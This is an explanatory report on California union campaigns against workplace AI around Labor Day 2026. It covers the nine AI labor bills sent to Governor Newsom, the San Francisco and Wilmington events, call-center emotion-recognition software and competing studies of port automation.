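# Union protests against AI in California around Labor Day 2026

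## The union campaign behind the protests

On Friday 4 September 2026, three days before Labor Day, union leaders gathered in downtown San Francisco to ask California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine bills on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. Fears of automation and job loss also surfaced around the Labor Day parade in Los Angeles. On 30 September, the last day he could act, Newsom signed seven of the nine bills and vetoed two (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

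### Labor Day, the unions and the calendar

Labor Day, the first Monday in September, is a public holiday that honors working people, much as 1 May does in other countries. New York unions held the first Labor Day parade in 1882, and Congress made the day a federal holiday in 1894. Most Americans treat it as the last long weekend of summer, but unions still march, and politicians seeking union votes often attend.

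The AFL-CIO, led by its president, Liz Shuler, is the largest federation of unions in the United States. Its state branch, the California Federation of Labor Unions ("the Federation"), represents 1,300 unions and 2.3 million members. A union negotiates pay and conditions with an employer, while a state labor federation mostly does politics for its member unions by lobbying the legislature, endorsing candidates and finding volunteers for their campaigns. The Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, is a former member of the State Assembly. Teamsters California, led by Peter Finn, is the state body of a union best known for organizing truck drivers and warehouse workers. The national Teamsters left the AFL-CIO in 2005, but in Sacramento the Teamsters and the Federation both publicly backed bills in the AI package, as did unions of nurses, actors and communications workers.

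Only a legislator can introduce a bill in California, but outside groups often propose one and look for a legislator to introduce it. The group is then called the bill's sponsor and the legislator its author. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator.) The bill needs a majority in both the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate, and if the second chamber amends it, the first has to vote again on the new text. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, though legislators have hardly ever done so in modern times.

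Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which restricts firing and discipline by software, and the Federation sponsored it. The Senate first passed the bill on 19 May. The Assembly later approved it 53 to 14, and the Senate gave its final approval 28 to 10, according to McNerney's office. Both margins were wide, but the Assembly vote was one short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so the outcome still depended on Newsom.

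Two deadlines shaped the campaign. The legislature had until 31 August to pass the bill, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026). Labor Day fell a week after the first deadline. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* reported that all nine bills were awaiting Newsom's decision when the unions met in San Francisco, so he was the only person left to lobby.

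### The February warning

The campaign began publicly on 4 February 2026, seven months before the protests, when Shuler and Gonzalez held a press conference near the State Capitol in Sacramento. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the heads of four state labor federations joined them, including those of Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition also included leaders from Nevada.

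The choice of states was the point of the event because of their role in presidential nominations. American parties pick their presidential candidates through a series of state votes, and the early states have more influence than their size suggests because their results can establish a candidate or end a campaign. Iowa and Nevada have traditionally voted early, and Georgia and North Carolina were competing for earlier places. Union members in such states knock on doors for Democratic candidates. Gonzalez said they would not have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for someone who ignored what was taking their jobs. Charlie Wishman, president of the Iowa Federation of Labor, said Newsom should expect union members and voters to ask about his record on AI before the Iowa caucuses.

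The Federation demanded limits on how managers use software that makes predictions about workers, advance notice of job cuts caused by AI, and curbs on workplace surveillance. Gonzalez announced that it would sponsor or support about two dozen bills during the year. In his CalMatters column *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*, Dan Walters quoted a paper for the event that described AI as an industry that "continues to proceed unchecked" and ruins workers' livelihoods. The AFL-CIO also spoke of "existential risks" to workers.

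Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protects workers "without killing jobs or innovation". Newsom had signed SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and had approved protections for performers' digital likenesses. He had done less about AI in ordinary workplaces, the issue the unions had come to discuss.

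### Why the unions aimed at Newsom

The unions' immediate grievance was Newsom's vetoes. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the predecessor of the No Robo Bosses Act, calling it "overly broad". He had also twice vetoed Teamsters-backed bills to protect truck drivers from autonomous vehicles. The legislature had passed these bills, so winning more votes there would not have solved the unions' problem.

California unions had also lost their usual means of pressure. Term limits require Newsom to leave office in January 2027, so they could not threaten him at the next state election. They could still affect his chances of becoming president. Walters noted that Newsom led very early polling for the 2028 Democratic nomination, and the AFL-CIO's national leadership, not its California branch, decides on presidential endorsements. That explains why Shuler and the out-of-state leaders flew in for a dispute that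 was formally about California employment law.

The threat concerned a presidential candidacy that Newsom had not yet announced. When reporters asked on 30 September about a deadline for deciding, he said "that moment will arrive when it arrives", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He had also told CNN that he would not run if Kamala Harris did. Still, he traveled in September to South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary, and few people in Sacramento seem to have doubted that he intended to run.

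The state budget gave the governor a reason to resist. California faced a projected deficit of $18 billion for the coming fiscal year and relies increasingly on AI for tax revenue, much of it from profits on investments. The day before the press conference, Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly committee that handles privacy and consumer protection, told a group of students that hurting the companies' bottom line would hurt the state. She said she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession while perhaps running for federal office.

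Newsom also had decades-old political ties to the technology industry, which was spending heavily on politics. Meta spent $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest figure ever. In the week of the press conference, it put $65 million into political action committees to support candidates friendly to AI. According to Walters, Newsom tended to favor bills that protect children and other vulnerable groups, and to oppose those that might slow the industry's growth. If Walters is right, the unions were asking Newsom to treat workers as another group in need of protection, even if protecting them might slow that growth.

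The unions had no easier route at the federal level. As Akin Gump noted in June, no federal statute dealt specifically with AI in employment. The White House had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws, and in March 2026 it recommended that federal law override them. Congress had not acted on that recommendation, so states could still legislate, but unions had reason to act quickly.

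### What the polls found

Union leaders in Sacramento described AI regulation as popular, and polls on the general question support that claim. Interpreting the results depends a good deal on who paid for each poll and what it asked.

The broadest figure comes from Gallup, which reported in September 2025 that 80% of Americans want rules on AI even if the technology develops more slowly as a result. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security nonprofit founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The question is fairly demanding because it includes a downside of regulation.

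Two surveys from 2025 cover California alone. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,601 adults in June and July for Carnegie California (2025), an office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Respondents wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems for safety, and the parties differed only slightly. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers and housing, commissioned the other survey with money from the MacArthur Foundation. In it, 70% of Californians wanted strong laws to make AI fair, and 59% were concerned that AI would benefit only wealthy corporations and not working people and the middle class, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*. The research firm behind Diffusion's *California AI Compass* surveyed 1,400 people in April and May, oversampling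 some groups, and gave a margin of error of 3.1 points.

None of these results is about workplace rules, but the polling firm DHM Research came closer with its April 2026 California Pulse survey, which covered AI use at work. In *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff*, 54% of employed Californians said they used AI tools on the job at least sometimes, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Most Californians nonetheless expected AI to hurt the state's economy and reduce the number of good jobs, and those who used it daily were only modestly more hopeful. So unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain why people want guardrails.

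The main evidence of support for particular workplace protections comes from the AFL-CIO itself. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reported that 85% agreed workers must know if AI is monitoring them, in a poll the AFL-CIO released with Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. Another AFL-CIO survey release reported support above 75% for every worker protection it tested, and described unions as the only institution with net positive trust on AI. A union federation that pays for a poll also helps choose the questions, and a right to know about monitoring seems to have no downside for the person answering. The independent polls make the direction of these results believable, but the exact percentages deserve less weight, and they do not measure support for the nine bills as written.

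### Newsom's order in May

Newsom's first substantial response was Executive Order N-6-26, which he signed on 21 May and which instructed state agencies to prepare for job losses from AI. CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026) noted that he signed it a day after Meta laid off 8,000 workers, with its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg citing AI in a memo to staff, and two days after the Senate passed the No Robo Bosses Act.

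The order mostly commissioned reports. These are the main deadlines, following Akin Gump's summary, with its 90-day and 180-day limits turned into dates:

| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2026 | Labor agency, business development office, Department of Finance | Review research on AI and the California labor market, and report on early warning signs of disruption |
| 19 August 2026 | Employment Development Department | Launch a dashboard that uses unemployment insurance data to measure AI's effect on jobs |
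| 15 October 2026 | Labor agency | Review how unions and employers bargain over AI, and whether state training programs fit the jobs that are growing |
| 15 October 2026 | Employment Development Department | Write a "playbook" for helping workers who lose jobs in occupations exposed to AI |
| 15 October 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Recommend ways to steer AI development toward the public good |
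| 17 November 2026 | Labor agency | Advise on using mass-layoff notices as an early warning, and on severance pay, stock and other support for displaced workers |
| Twice a year to the end of 2027 | Employment Development Department | Summarize what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring |

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) published the dashboard, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, early, on 25 June. They built it with the state employment department, using unemployment insurance claims.

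*Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026) lists worker ownership of companies and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in investments, among the policies to explore. The law firm Reed Smith alerted its clients to the October task on the public good because the recommendations could include mandatory programs that redirect part of AI companies' revenue. Such programs could amount to a state levy on AI firms.

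But the order put no new duty on any private employer. Akin Gump told its clients that the order did not have the force of law and dealt with AI's effects on the labor market, not directly with AI systems. Much of the order concerned what happens to people after they lose a job, while the unions' bills concerned what an employer may do beforehand. SEIU Local 1000, which represents state employees, cautiously welcomed the order. Its president, Anica Walls, was glad that Newsom was "finally acknowledging" the problem and said workers could not be treated as an afterthought. Reed Smith was more cynical about the schedule. It noted that most of the reports were due by October, in the last months of Newsom's governorship, and said they might serve as a talking point in a presidential campaign.

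The order did not relieve the pressure, and by the end of the session on 31 August, nine AI bills with union co-sponsors had passed both chambers, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). In September, Shuler wrote to Newsom to urge him to approve them. She dropped the apocalyptic tone of February and described the nine bills as "a floor", a minimum that would protect workers from the worst abuses and leave room for adjustment as the technology advances.

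## San Francisco, 4 September: union leaders ask Newsom to sign nine bills

The San Francisco gathering took place downtown on the Friday before Labor Day. CBS News quoted Lorena Gonzalez of the Federation, Peter Finn of Teamsters California and healthcare worker Nicolle Pillion, but did not name an organizer or venue or give an attendance figure. The Federation and the Teamsters had co-sponsored several of the bills, so they are the most likely organizers. The written story says union leaders "gathered", and the video version, Lin's *Union workers rally in San Francisco against AI advances and workplace effects*, calls the event a rally, but neither suggests a mass demonstration.

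The nine bills were among more than 20 AI bills sent to Newsom, according to *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026). The full set included rules for protecting children, health care and education. On the day of the gathering, Newsom signed his Labor Day proclamation, which the Office of the Governor of California (2026) published on the holiday. In it he credits workers and labor organizations with making work safer and fairer, and praises workers who "drive our innovation". The proclamation was ceremonial and did not commit him to signing any of the bills.

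This was Newsom's last signing period, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). Unlike in 2025, the unions could not answer a veto by sending him a revised bill. Anything he vetoed would have to wait for a new governor and a new legislature. Most bills he signed would take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Nicolle Pillion's account

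Pillion is a teleservice representative for a major hospital, where she helps patients with urgent symptoms schedule appointments. Around January 2026, the hospital began monitoring her calls with what she described as "emotion recognition software". She said the software repeatedly rates her as lacking empathy during calls and displays pop-ups with instructions to change how she sounds.

Pillion objected mainly because she worried that the pop-ups could distract workers from listening for signs of an emergency when patients call about urgent symptoms. She called the software "frustrating, distracting, and to me, discriminatory". She also said that healthcare workers could not wait for someone else to fix the problem.

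All of this is Pillion's own description. CBS News did not name the hospital or the software company and carried no reply from either, so there is no independent account of what the product measures, how accurate it is or what the hospital does with the results. Pillion did not say, for example, whether managers see her scores.

Software of the kind she described exists. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 1883, a workplace surveillance bill, describes emotion recognition as inferring a person's emotional state from biometric data such as facial expression, heart rate, skin conductance or tone of voice. It cites a product from Verint, formerly Cogito, that monitored call center workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana. The Outline's *This software encourages call center workers to do more emotional labor* had already described how Cogito's on-screen cues guided MetLife employees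 through their conversations. Her account is therefore plausible, but none of this shows that her hospital uses that product.

The closest documented parallel in a California hospital system is at Kaiser Permanente, the state's largest private employer. Nurses told The Markup, in *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), that Kaiser began testing an AI tool in summer 2024 that assessed empathy and tone in nurses' and patients' voices. One anonymous nurse said the AI did not understand the job and "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition asking for transparency, patient privacy and respect for their professional judgment. The test ended in November 2024, but managers told union representatives they might bring the tool back.

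There is no public evidence that Pillion works for Kaiser or has any other connection to it, and the software she described arrived more than a year after Kaiser's test ended.

Employers have defended such tools as aids to training and quality. Kaiser declined to answer The Markup's questions about the empathy tool, but said that its contact center tools support quality assurance and that humans review and oversee them. Burger King's AI assistant Patty, which is in employees' headsets, can detect phrases associated with friendliness. The company said it would use Patty for coaching and not to track individual employees, according to HR Dive. The California Hospital Association opposes AB 1883 as part of a coalition, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

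If Pillion's hospital uses the software only for coaching, she has less reason to fear for her job, but the pop-ups still appear while a patient is describing symptoms. She objected most to this live coaching. A tool that scored recordings after the call would not distract her in the same way, though it would still rate her voice.

Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University surveyed call centers in four developed countries in 2023. According to The Markup's summary, workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. A survey like this cannot easily separate the effect of the software from the effect of working for a demanding employer. Doellgast argues that stress and burnout lead to mistakes, which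 are more dangerous in health care. However, no one seems to have measured whether empathy prompts cause staff to miss emergencies.

The charge of discrimination is even harder to assess because Pillion's quoted remarks do not explain it. She may have meant that the software penalizes certain voices. Debru Carthan, who sits on a union committee on AI at Kaiser, similarly worried that a tone detector could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. Testing this would require scores broken down by workers' backgrounds, which probably only employers and software companies have.

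### Three harms and three kinds of remedy

Union leaders at the gathering warned about displacement, surveillance and workplace decisions made by algorithms. They presented these as parts of one problem. A single employer may well do all three, but each can happen without the others. A call center can score its employees' voices for years without cutting a job. A company can give a whole department's work to a chatbot without ever having monitored anyone in it. A delivery firm's software can suspend a driver over late deliveries without using a microphone or camera.

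Displacement, surveillance and decisions by algorithm also require different evidence. Showing displacement means estimating how many people would have had jobs without AI, which is difficult because interest rates, trade and ordinary business failures also affect employment. Surveillance is easier to establish because it depends on what the employer has installed. A worker can also object to it while having a secure job and excellent reviews. Disputes over decisions by algorithm are about whether the software's assessment of a particular worker was correct and whether anyone with authority checked it.

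In the California Federation of Labor Unions' (2026) summary, its bills offer different remedies. SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and has the state study AI's effect on hiring. AB 1883 bans tools that infer workers' emotional states or collect their neural data. SB 947 bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire someone without human oversight and corroborating data.

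None of these can replace another. Pillion complained about surveillance. She did not say that the hospital had disciplined her or planned to replace her. Better notice of layoffs would not stop the pop-ups. A ban on emotion recognition would stop them if its wording covers her software, but it would not save her job if the hospital later gave her calls to a voice bot.

Still, one harm can lead to another. Kaiser's call center nurses told The Markup that the length of their calls counted toward monthly performance scores, and that calls over 15 minutes routinely brought criticism or a meeting with managers. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. If the nurses are right, the company already uses monitoring to make decisions about them. Employers also use surveillance data to train AI to do a job, so monitoring could lead to displacement. I think these links are the best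 argument for treating the bills as a package, though each bill needs its own justification.

"Big tech is rolling out AI in a manner that focuses on automation," Finn said, "displacing workers." On this view, job losses result from how companies choose to use AI, and companies could instead build tools that help workers do their jobs. This is easier to defend than the claim that AI must destroy jobs.

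Finn's argument is only loosely related to the bills his union co-sponsored. The California Federation of Labor Unions lists the Teamsters as co-sponsors of SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331, which bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. None of the three stops an employer from automating a job. The Federation alone sponsored SB 951, the layoff bill. The Teamsters' earlier bills on driverless trucks, which Newsom vetoed, addressed displacement more directly.

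Gonzalez focused on decisions made by algorithms. She described the Federation's aim as "no AI boss" and said that "no non-humans should be able to fire you or discipline you". This principle leaves open how far a manager may rely on software, since a manager could simply approve every dismissal the software recommends. SB 947 addresses this problem by requiring corroborating data, so a manager's signature alone would not be enough.

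### The "Stop AI" rally outside Kaiser

Steve Zeltzer, a San Francisco labor activist, held a separate "Stop AI" rally with a small group outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in the city. He told CBS News that AI was "an existential crisis", that chatbots were out of control and that "there needs to be a halt to it".

The AFL-CIO had also used the word "existential" in February, but it went on to ask for regulation. The nine bills set conditions on how employers use AI, so most of them would have nothing to regulate if AI use stopped. Newsom could also sign them by the end of the month, whereas Zeltzer, in his quoted remarks, did not say who should halt what. He could have meant the development of new models, public chatbots or the use of AI in hospitals. A person who wants a halt could still support the nine bills as a first step, and there is no report of a quarrel between the two groups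 that day.

Stop AI is also the name of a San Francisco protest group. One of its activists, Kaufmyn, is a former professor and labor organizer at City College of San Francisco who hoped to win over the city's Board of Supervisors, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. CBS News did not say whether the group was involved in Zeltzer's rally.

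Kaiser was an obvious place to protest. Its nurses had held a one-day strike against AI in March, and in July the California Nurses Association began negotiating a contract for 25,000 of them, with AI a likely issue. Kaiser was also in talks with 2,400 mental health workers in Northern California, some of whom feared it would replace them with AI. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* describes a city hearing where therapists criticized Kaiser's proposed contract terms. The city had an interest in the matter because Kaiser is the largest health insurer for its employees.

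Kaiser Permanente (2026) had already said it was "categorically untrue" that it intends to replace mental health clinicians with AI. It said that AI does not make care decisions and that it had increased the number of its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% over five years. That growth is decent evidence against large-scale replacement of therapists so far, but we can infer little from it about call center staff, or about what Kaiser will do as the technology improves.

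### "Get the skills"

CBS News also interviewed Michael Bernick, who once ran the state's Employment Development Department and is now counsel at the law firm Duane Morris. He advised workers "not to worry about it, as much as get the skills".

Bernick, who has followed the job market for nearly half a century, said he had never seen a technological change move as fast as AI, and he thought this speed explained much of the anxiety. But he said California's labor force data for "the past couple of months" showed no significant overall effect on job creation or destruction.

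This is a narrow claim, because it covers only a couple of months and a statewide total can hide losses in one occupation if other employers are hiring. It is still a fair challenge to Finn, who spoke of displacement as already happening. It has no bearing on Pillion's complaint, which would be just as serious with full employment. Bernick's advice about skills does not help Pillion much either, because she already has a job and experience in it, and she disputes the software's assessment of her voice.

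The union leaders replied that they wanted the state to make rules before workers began losing jobs. This is slightly at odds with Finn's statement, since they seem to accept that the main losses are still to come. But their argument for acting early does not depend on Bernick being wrong about the data.

The reply is convincing for SB 951, because a duty to disclose layoffs caused by AI would be a small burden on employers if such layoffs are rare, and the disclosures would help settle the disagreement with Bernick. It would be a weaker argument for banning automation outright, because the state would give up real benefits to prevent losses that might never happen. The unions hardly need it for the bills on surveillance and dismissal, since employers already monitor workers with software and the unions could argue from cases like Pillion's.

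## The Los Angeles parade and other events of Labor Day week

On Labor Day, Monday 7 September, several thousand people joined a union parade in Wilmington, a Los Angeles neighborhood beside the port. The organizers named AI as a threat to workers in their invitation. There is almost no other evidence that AI was a theme of the day, because no published report seems to mention a marcher, sign or speech about it.

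### The Wilmington parade

The Los Angeles/Long Beach Harbor Labor Coalition (2026) organized the parade, its 47th. Marchers set off at 10 a.m. from Broad Avenue and E Street and walked about a mile, west to Avalon Boulevard and then north to Banning Park. A free picnic and rally followed in the park, with 40 booths for unions and labor groups.

City News Service, a regional wire agency, reported in *Bass, Raman Among Participants in Wilmington Labor Day Parade* (2026) that Mayor Karen Bass joined the parade, as did City Councilwoman Nithya Raman, her opponent in the election on 3 November. The coalition planned to introduce elected officials from the stage but barred them from giving speeches or handing out campaign material. In San Francisco, by contrast, the unions had come with a request for one politician.

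In its invitation, posted in July, the coalition wrote that working people faced many challenges, "specifically artificial intelligence (AI)", and predicted that AI "will create job loss and economic hardship to many communities". It also complained that AI and robots pay no taxes and contribute nothing to pension or health funds. It proposed collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies design and introduce the technology. The invitation did not mention Newsom or the nine bills.

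Even the invitation is imperfect evidence of what people were worried about in 2026, because the coalition may have written some of it for an earlier parade. One date in it has the year 2025, and its latest examples of bargaining over AI are the Hollywood writers and actors, who struck in 2023.

The City News Service report does not mention AI, probably in part because of its timing. The local news site MyNewsLA posted it at about 11:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the rally program was due to begin, so the agency could list the planned speakers but could hardly report what they said. The agency's morning preview, *Thousands to Gather for Wilmington Parade* (2026), lists the same program, and KFI AM 640's *Bass, Raman Among Participants in Wilmington Labor Day Parade* (2026) is the same wire story. Someone may well have talked about AI at the rally that afternoon, but this record gives little basis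 for calling the parade a protest against AI.

AI was at most one concern among several, and the two planned speakers came from other disputes. One was an employee of the gas utility SoCalGas. The other was from Starbucks Workers United, a union formed in 2021 that was still negotiating a contract with the coffee chain. Since 25 August it had been asking customers to pledge a boycott. The union wanted at least $17 an hour for its lowest-paid baristas, at least three workers on the floor at all times, and more hours for current staff before Starbucks hired anyone new. Yvonne Wheeler, president of the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor, told City News Service that working people felt squeezed by "billionaires and corporate greed".

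### The SoCalGas call centers

The SoCalGas dispute comes closer to the argument about AI, though it was formally about sending jobs abroad. SoCalGas serves about 5.9 million customers in Central and Southern California. Its workers were trying to stop the company from outsourcing call center jobs to other countries, according to Kristal Romero, the county federation's press secretary. In July, Local 132 of the Utility Workers Union of America (UWUA) rallied outside the company's call center in San Dimas. The LA Fed's *Utility Workers Host Informational Rally* (2026) lists service quality, data protection and the harm to local families when jobs leave among the union's reasons, but does not list AI.

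A month earlier, SoCalGas had described its call centers to state regulators as part of a request to raise its rates. *Prepared Direct Testimony of Don Widjaja* (Widjaja, 2026) lists a center in San Dimas with room for about 66 customer service representatives and one in Redlands with room for about 72, and says another 186 work remotely. The call centers and automated systems together handle more than 10 million customer contacts a year. Widjaja's account of the call centers does not mention sending work abroad. It forecasts about ten more full-time positions than in 2025, mostly to answer calls faster and handle more calls about unpaid bills.

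This is hard to reconcile with the union's complaint but does not refute it. A rate request forecasts costs and does not show where outside contractors work. There seems to be no public figure for how many jobs SoCalGas has moved abroad or plans to move.

SoCalGas was also automating customer service. Customers can check a balance or schedule some services through what the company calls an "Intelligent Virtual Assistant", and representatives use software that guides them during calls, partly to make the calls shorter. SoCalGas' *2028 General Rate Request* (2026), a fact sheet for customers, lists "automating certain customer support functions" among the ways the company had reduced costs. If customers do more for themselves and calls are shorter, SoCalGas needs fewer representatives for the same number of customers, so automation could reduce the staff at San Dimas even if no work went abroad.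 But the union did not make this argument in its published complaint, and SoCalGas did not say that anyone had lost a job to automation.

The remedy depends on whether a representative loses her job to a foreign contractor or a virtual assistant, though the difference may not matter much to her. The bills on dismissal by software, layoff notices and emotion recognition would not stop a company from moving a call center overseas, but a union contract can limit outsourcing. UWUA had already won a limit on contract work in its four-year contract with SoCalGas. According to UWUA's *Hard-Fought Win* (2025), the company promised that its own employees would do 70% of the work by the end of 2026, up from 60%.

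### Automation at the ports

People in Wilmington were arguing about machines and jobs long before chatbots. The neighboring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, known as the San Pedro Bay complex, handle roughly 40% of US container imports from Asia. The dockworkers belong to the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) and earned an average of $62.44 an hour in 2021, according to *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022). Many live nearby. In Wilmington and neighboring Harbor City, they account for 9.4% of wage earners' spending at local businesses, so a loss of dock work would also hurt people who have never worked at the port.

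The union has repeatedly accepted new technology in exchange for better pay and benefits. Nacht and Henry (2022), in *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, trace this bargain to the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960. A 2002 contract opened the docks to digital technology after a dispute that shut West Coast ports for 11 days. In 2008 the ILWU agreed to allow "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals", though it has still resisted specific projects.

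Automated cargo equipment first arrived at the Port of Los Angeles in 2014, according to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork*. At an automated terminal, software helps remote operators run the cranes that unload ships, while operators at a traditional terminal sit in booths on top of the cranes. Driverless vehicles carry the containers across the automated terminal's yard, and automated cranes stack them, often overnight, so they are ready for trucks and trains in the morning. At the Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT), four people at consoles can control all 48 cranes, according to the public radio outlet LAist.

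These machines differ from the AI that unions were protesting in San Francisco. Port automation mostly moves containers along known paths in a closed yard, and it began years before companies had chatbots that could hold a conversation. It is also expensive and slow. The operator TraPac spent $700 million to automate part of its Los Angeles terminal, and LBCT spent $1.4 billion. Nacht and Henry estimate that full automation takes 15 years or more to implement. SoCalGas, by contrast, asked regulators for an extra $300,000 a year to keep its call guidance software. Unions can have years to bargain over an automated terminal, but call center workers may get very little warning of a new software subscription.

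The ports are therefore a weak guide to how quickly AI will affect office work. They show more clearly how hard it is to count the jobs, because two 2022 studies of the same two terminals reached opposite conclusions.

### Two studies of the same terminals

Both studies appeared just before the dockworkers' contract expired on 1 July 2022, and each side in the negotiations paid for one. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators, commissioned Nacht and Henry's report in May. The ILWU funded the study released on 29 June by Flaming and Burns of the Economic Roundtable, a nonprofit research group.

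Nacht and Henry compared paid union hours in 2015 and 2021, using data from the employers' association and the two ports. Hours rose by 31.5% at the two automated terminals, LBCT and TraPac, compared with 13.9% at the terminals without automation. The number of containers at the automated terminals more than doubled. Nacht and Henry concluded that automation had raised demand for dockworkers because the more efficient terminals handled so much more cargo.

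Flaming and Burns instead estimated how much work the machines had replaced. They put the loss at 572 full-time-equivalent jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021, and called this estimate conservative. Each full-time-equivalent job is 2,080 hours of work a year, which several part-time workers may share. The total comes to about 1.2 million hours, or 6% of the roughly 19.5 million hours of cargo work at the two ports in a typical year.

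Both results could be right. Suppose a terminal handled 100 containers with 100 hours of work in 2015. Under the pattern that Nacht and Henry describe, it would have handled at least 200 containers with 131.5 hours in 2021. The employers can point to the 31.5 additional hours, but the union can reply that 200 containers would have taken 200 hours at the 2015 rate, 68.5 more than were worked. By the employers' own figures, labor per container fell by at least a third.

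Most of the disagreement is about where the extra containers came from. If automation attracted cargo that would otherwise have gone to Canada or the East Coast, it brought work to Southern California, but if the cargo would have come to San Pedro Bay anyway, perhaps to the terminal next door, the machines reduced total work there. Neither the growth in hours nor the 572 figure shows which happened.

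Nacht and Henry report that the registered ILWU workforce in Los Angeles and Long Beach grew by 11.2% from 2015 to 2021, compared with 8.4% at the other West Coast ports. But only two of the 13 container terminals had automated operations in those years, so the figures are weak evidence of how automation affected employment.

Their choice of years is also a problem. They treat 2015 as the last year before automated operations, although the first automated equipment arrived in Los Angeles in 2014. And 2021 was a record year, when pandemic shopping pushed the two ports to 20 million container units, 17% more than in 2020. The comparison with conventional terminals partly corrects for the boom, since those terminals had it too. But Nacht and Henry left out mechanics and port guards, so they may have understated the gains from automation if the machines created more repair work.

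The Economic Roundtable's study has its own weaknesses. Its estimate of eliminated jobs depends on how much cargo and labor the terminals would have had without the machines, which nobody can observe. Flaming and Burns also cite international research in which automated ports were 7 to 15% less productive than conventional ones, while Nacht and Henry found that LBCT and TraPac handled up to twice as many containers per hour of union labor and 44% more per acre. These figures measure different things, and a worldwide average is weak evidence about two particular terminals. Still, the low productivity elsewhere is a reason to doubt that automation always brings in more cargo.

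No union dockworker was laid off in the years when the 572 jobs were lost, according to an NPR story on LAist, because the contract guarantees base wages. Eligible members who cannot find full-time work receive up to 40 hours' pay a week until they retire. The loss therefore probably affected registered members less than casual workers and people the ports would otherwise have hired later. This displacement is easy to miss because layoff counts do not include people who were never hired.

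An ILWU official accused the employers' report of hiding the impact of job losses, according to AJOT's *Do automated LA and Long Beach container terminals generate more work*. The ILWU estimated that automation had eliminated two-thirds of the longshore jobs at LBCT, a much larger loss than the Roundtable's figure. The terminal would not confirm any number to LAist, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The Pacific Maritime Association's *SoCal Port Sustainability Report* (2019) said any reduction in the terminal workforce would have a "negligible effect" on the local economy, but three years later the employers were promoting automation as a source of work.

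### The ports since 2022

The ILWU and the employers agreed on a new contract in 2023 that runs until 2028, but it did not end the dispute over automation. The state had commissioned its own study under a 2020 law, AB 639, and both the union and the employers' association sat on the panel that guided it. By the time of the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023), nine years after the first machines arrived, three of the complex's 12 terminals used some automation and a fourth was reportedly planning to.

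The UCLA study covered more than the number of jobs. According to the UCLA Labor Center's summary, industry stakeholders broadly agreed that automation could create immediate safety risks and lead to more surveillance and control of workers. Unions raised similar concerns about call center software in 2026.

East Coast and Gulf Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, went on strike in October 2024 with automation as a central issue. In a later report, the Pacific Maritime Association still warned that Los Angeles and Long Beach trailed their global competitors in efficiency and were losing market share. The employers see this as a reason to modernize further. It could also suggest that two automated terminals had done little to win cargo back, although the ports might have lost even more without them.

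In 2022, the Economic Roundtable recommended that terminal operators pay a fee on new automated equipment to offset the public cost of lost jobs, and a state tax to replace the income and payroll taxes that dockworkers would have paid. The Harbor Labor Coalition's complaint that robots pay no taxes reflects similar reasoning. None of the nine bills on Newsom's desk included a robot tax, so on this point the Wilmington organizers were asking for more than the unions in San Francisco.

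### San Jose and other events

A much smaller event six days before the parade provides better evidence of workers talking about AI. On 1 September, dozens of people gathered outside San Jose City Hall to launch the People's Tech Coalition, which brings together South Bay unions, community organizations, nonprofits and youth groups. San José Spotlight (2026) reported that the coalition demanded more control over workers' personal data, stronger guardrails on AI tools at work, and a guaranteed say for workers in decisions about new technology.

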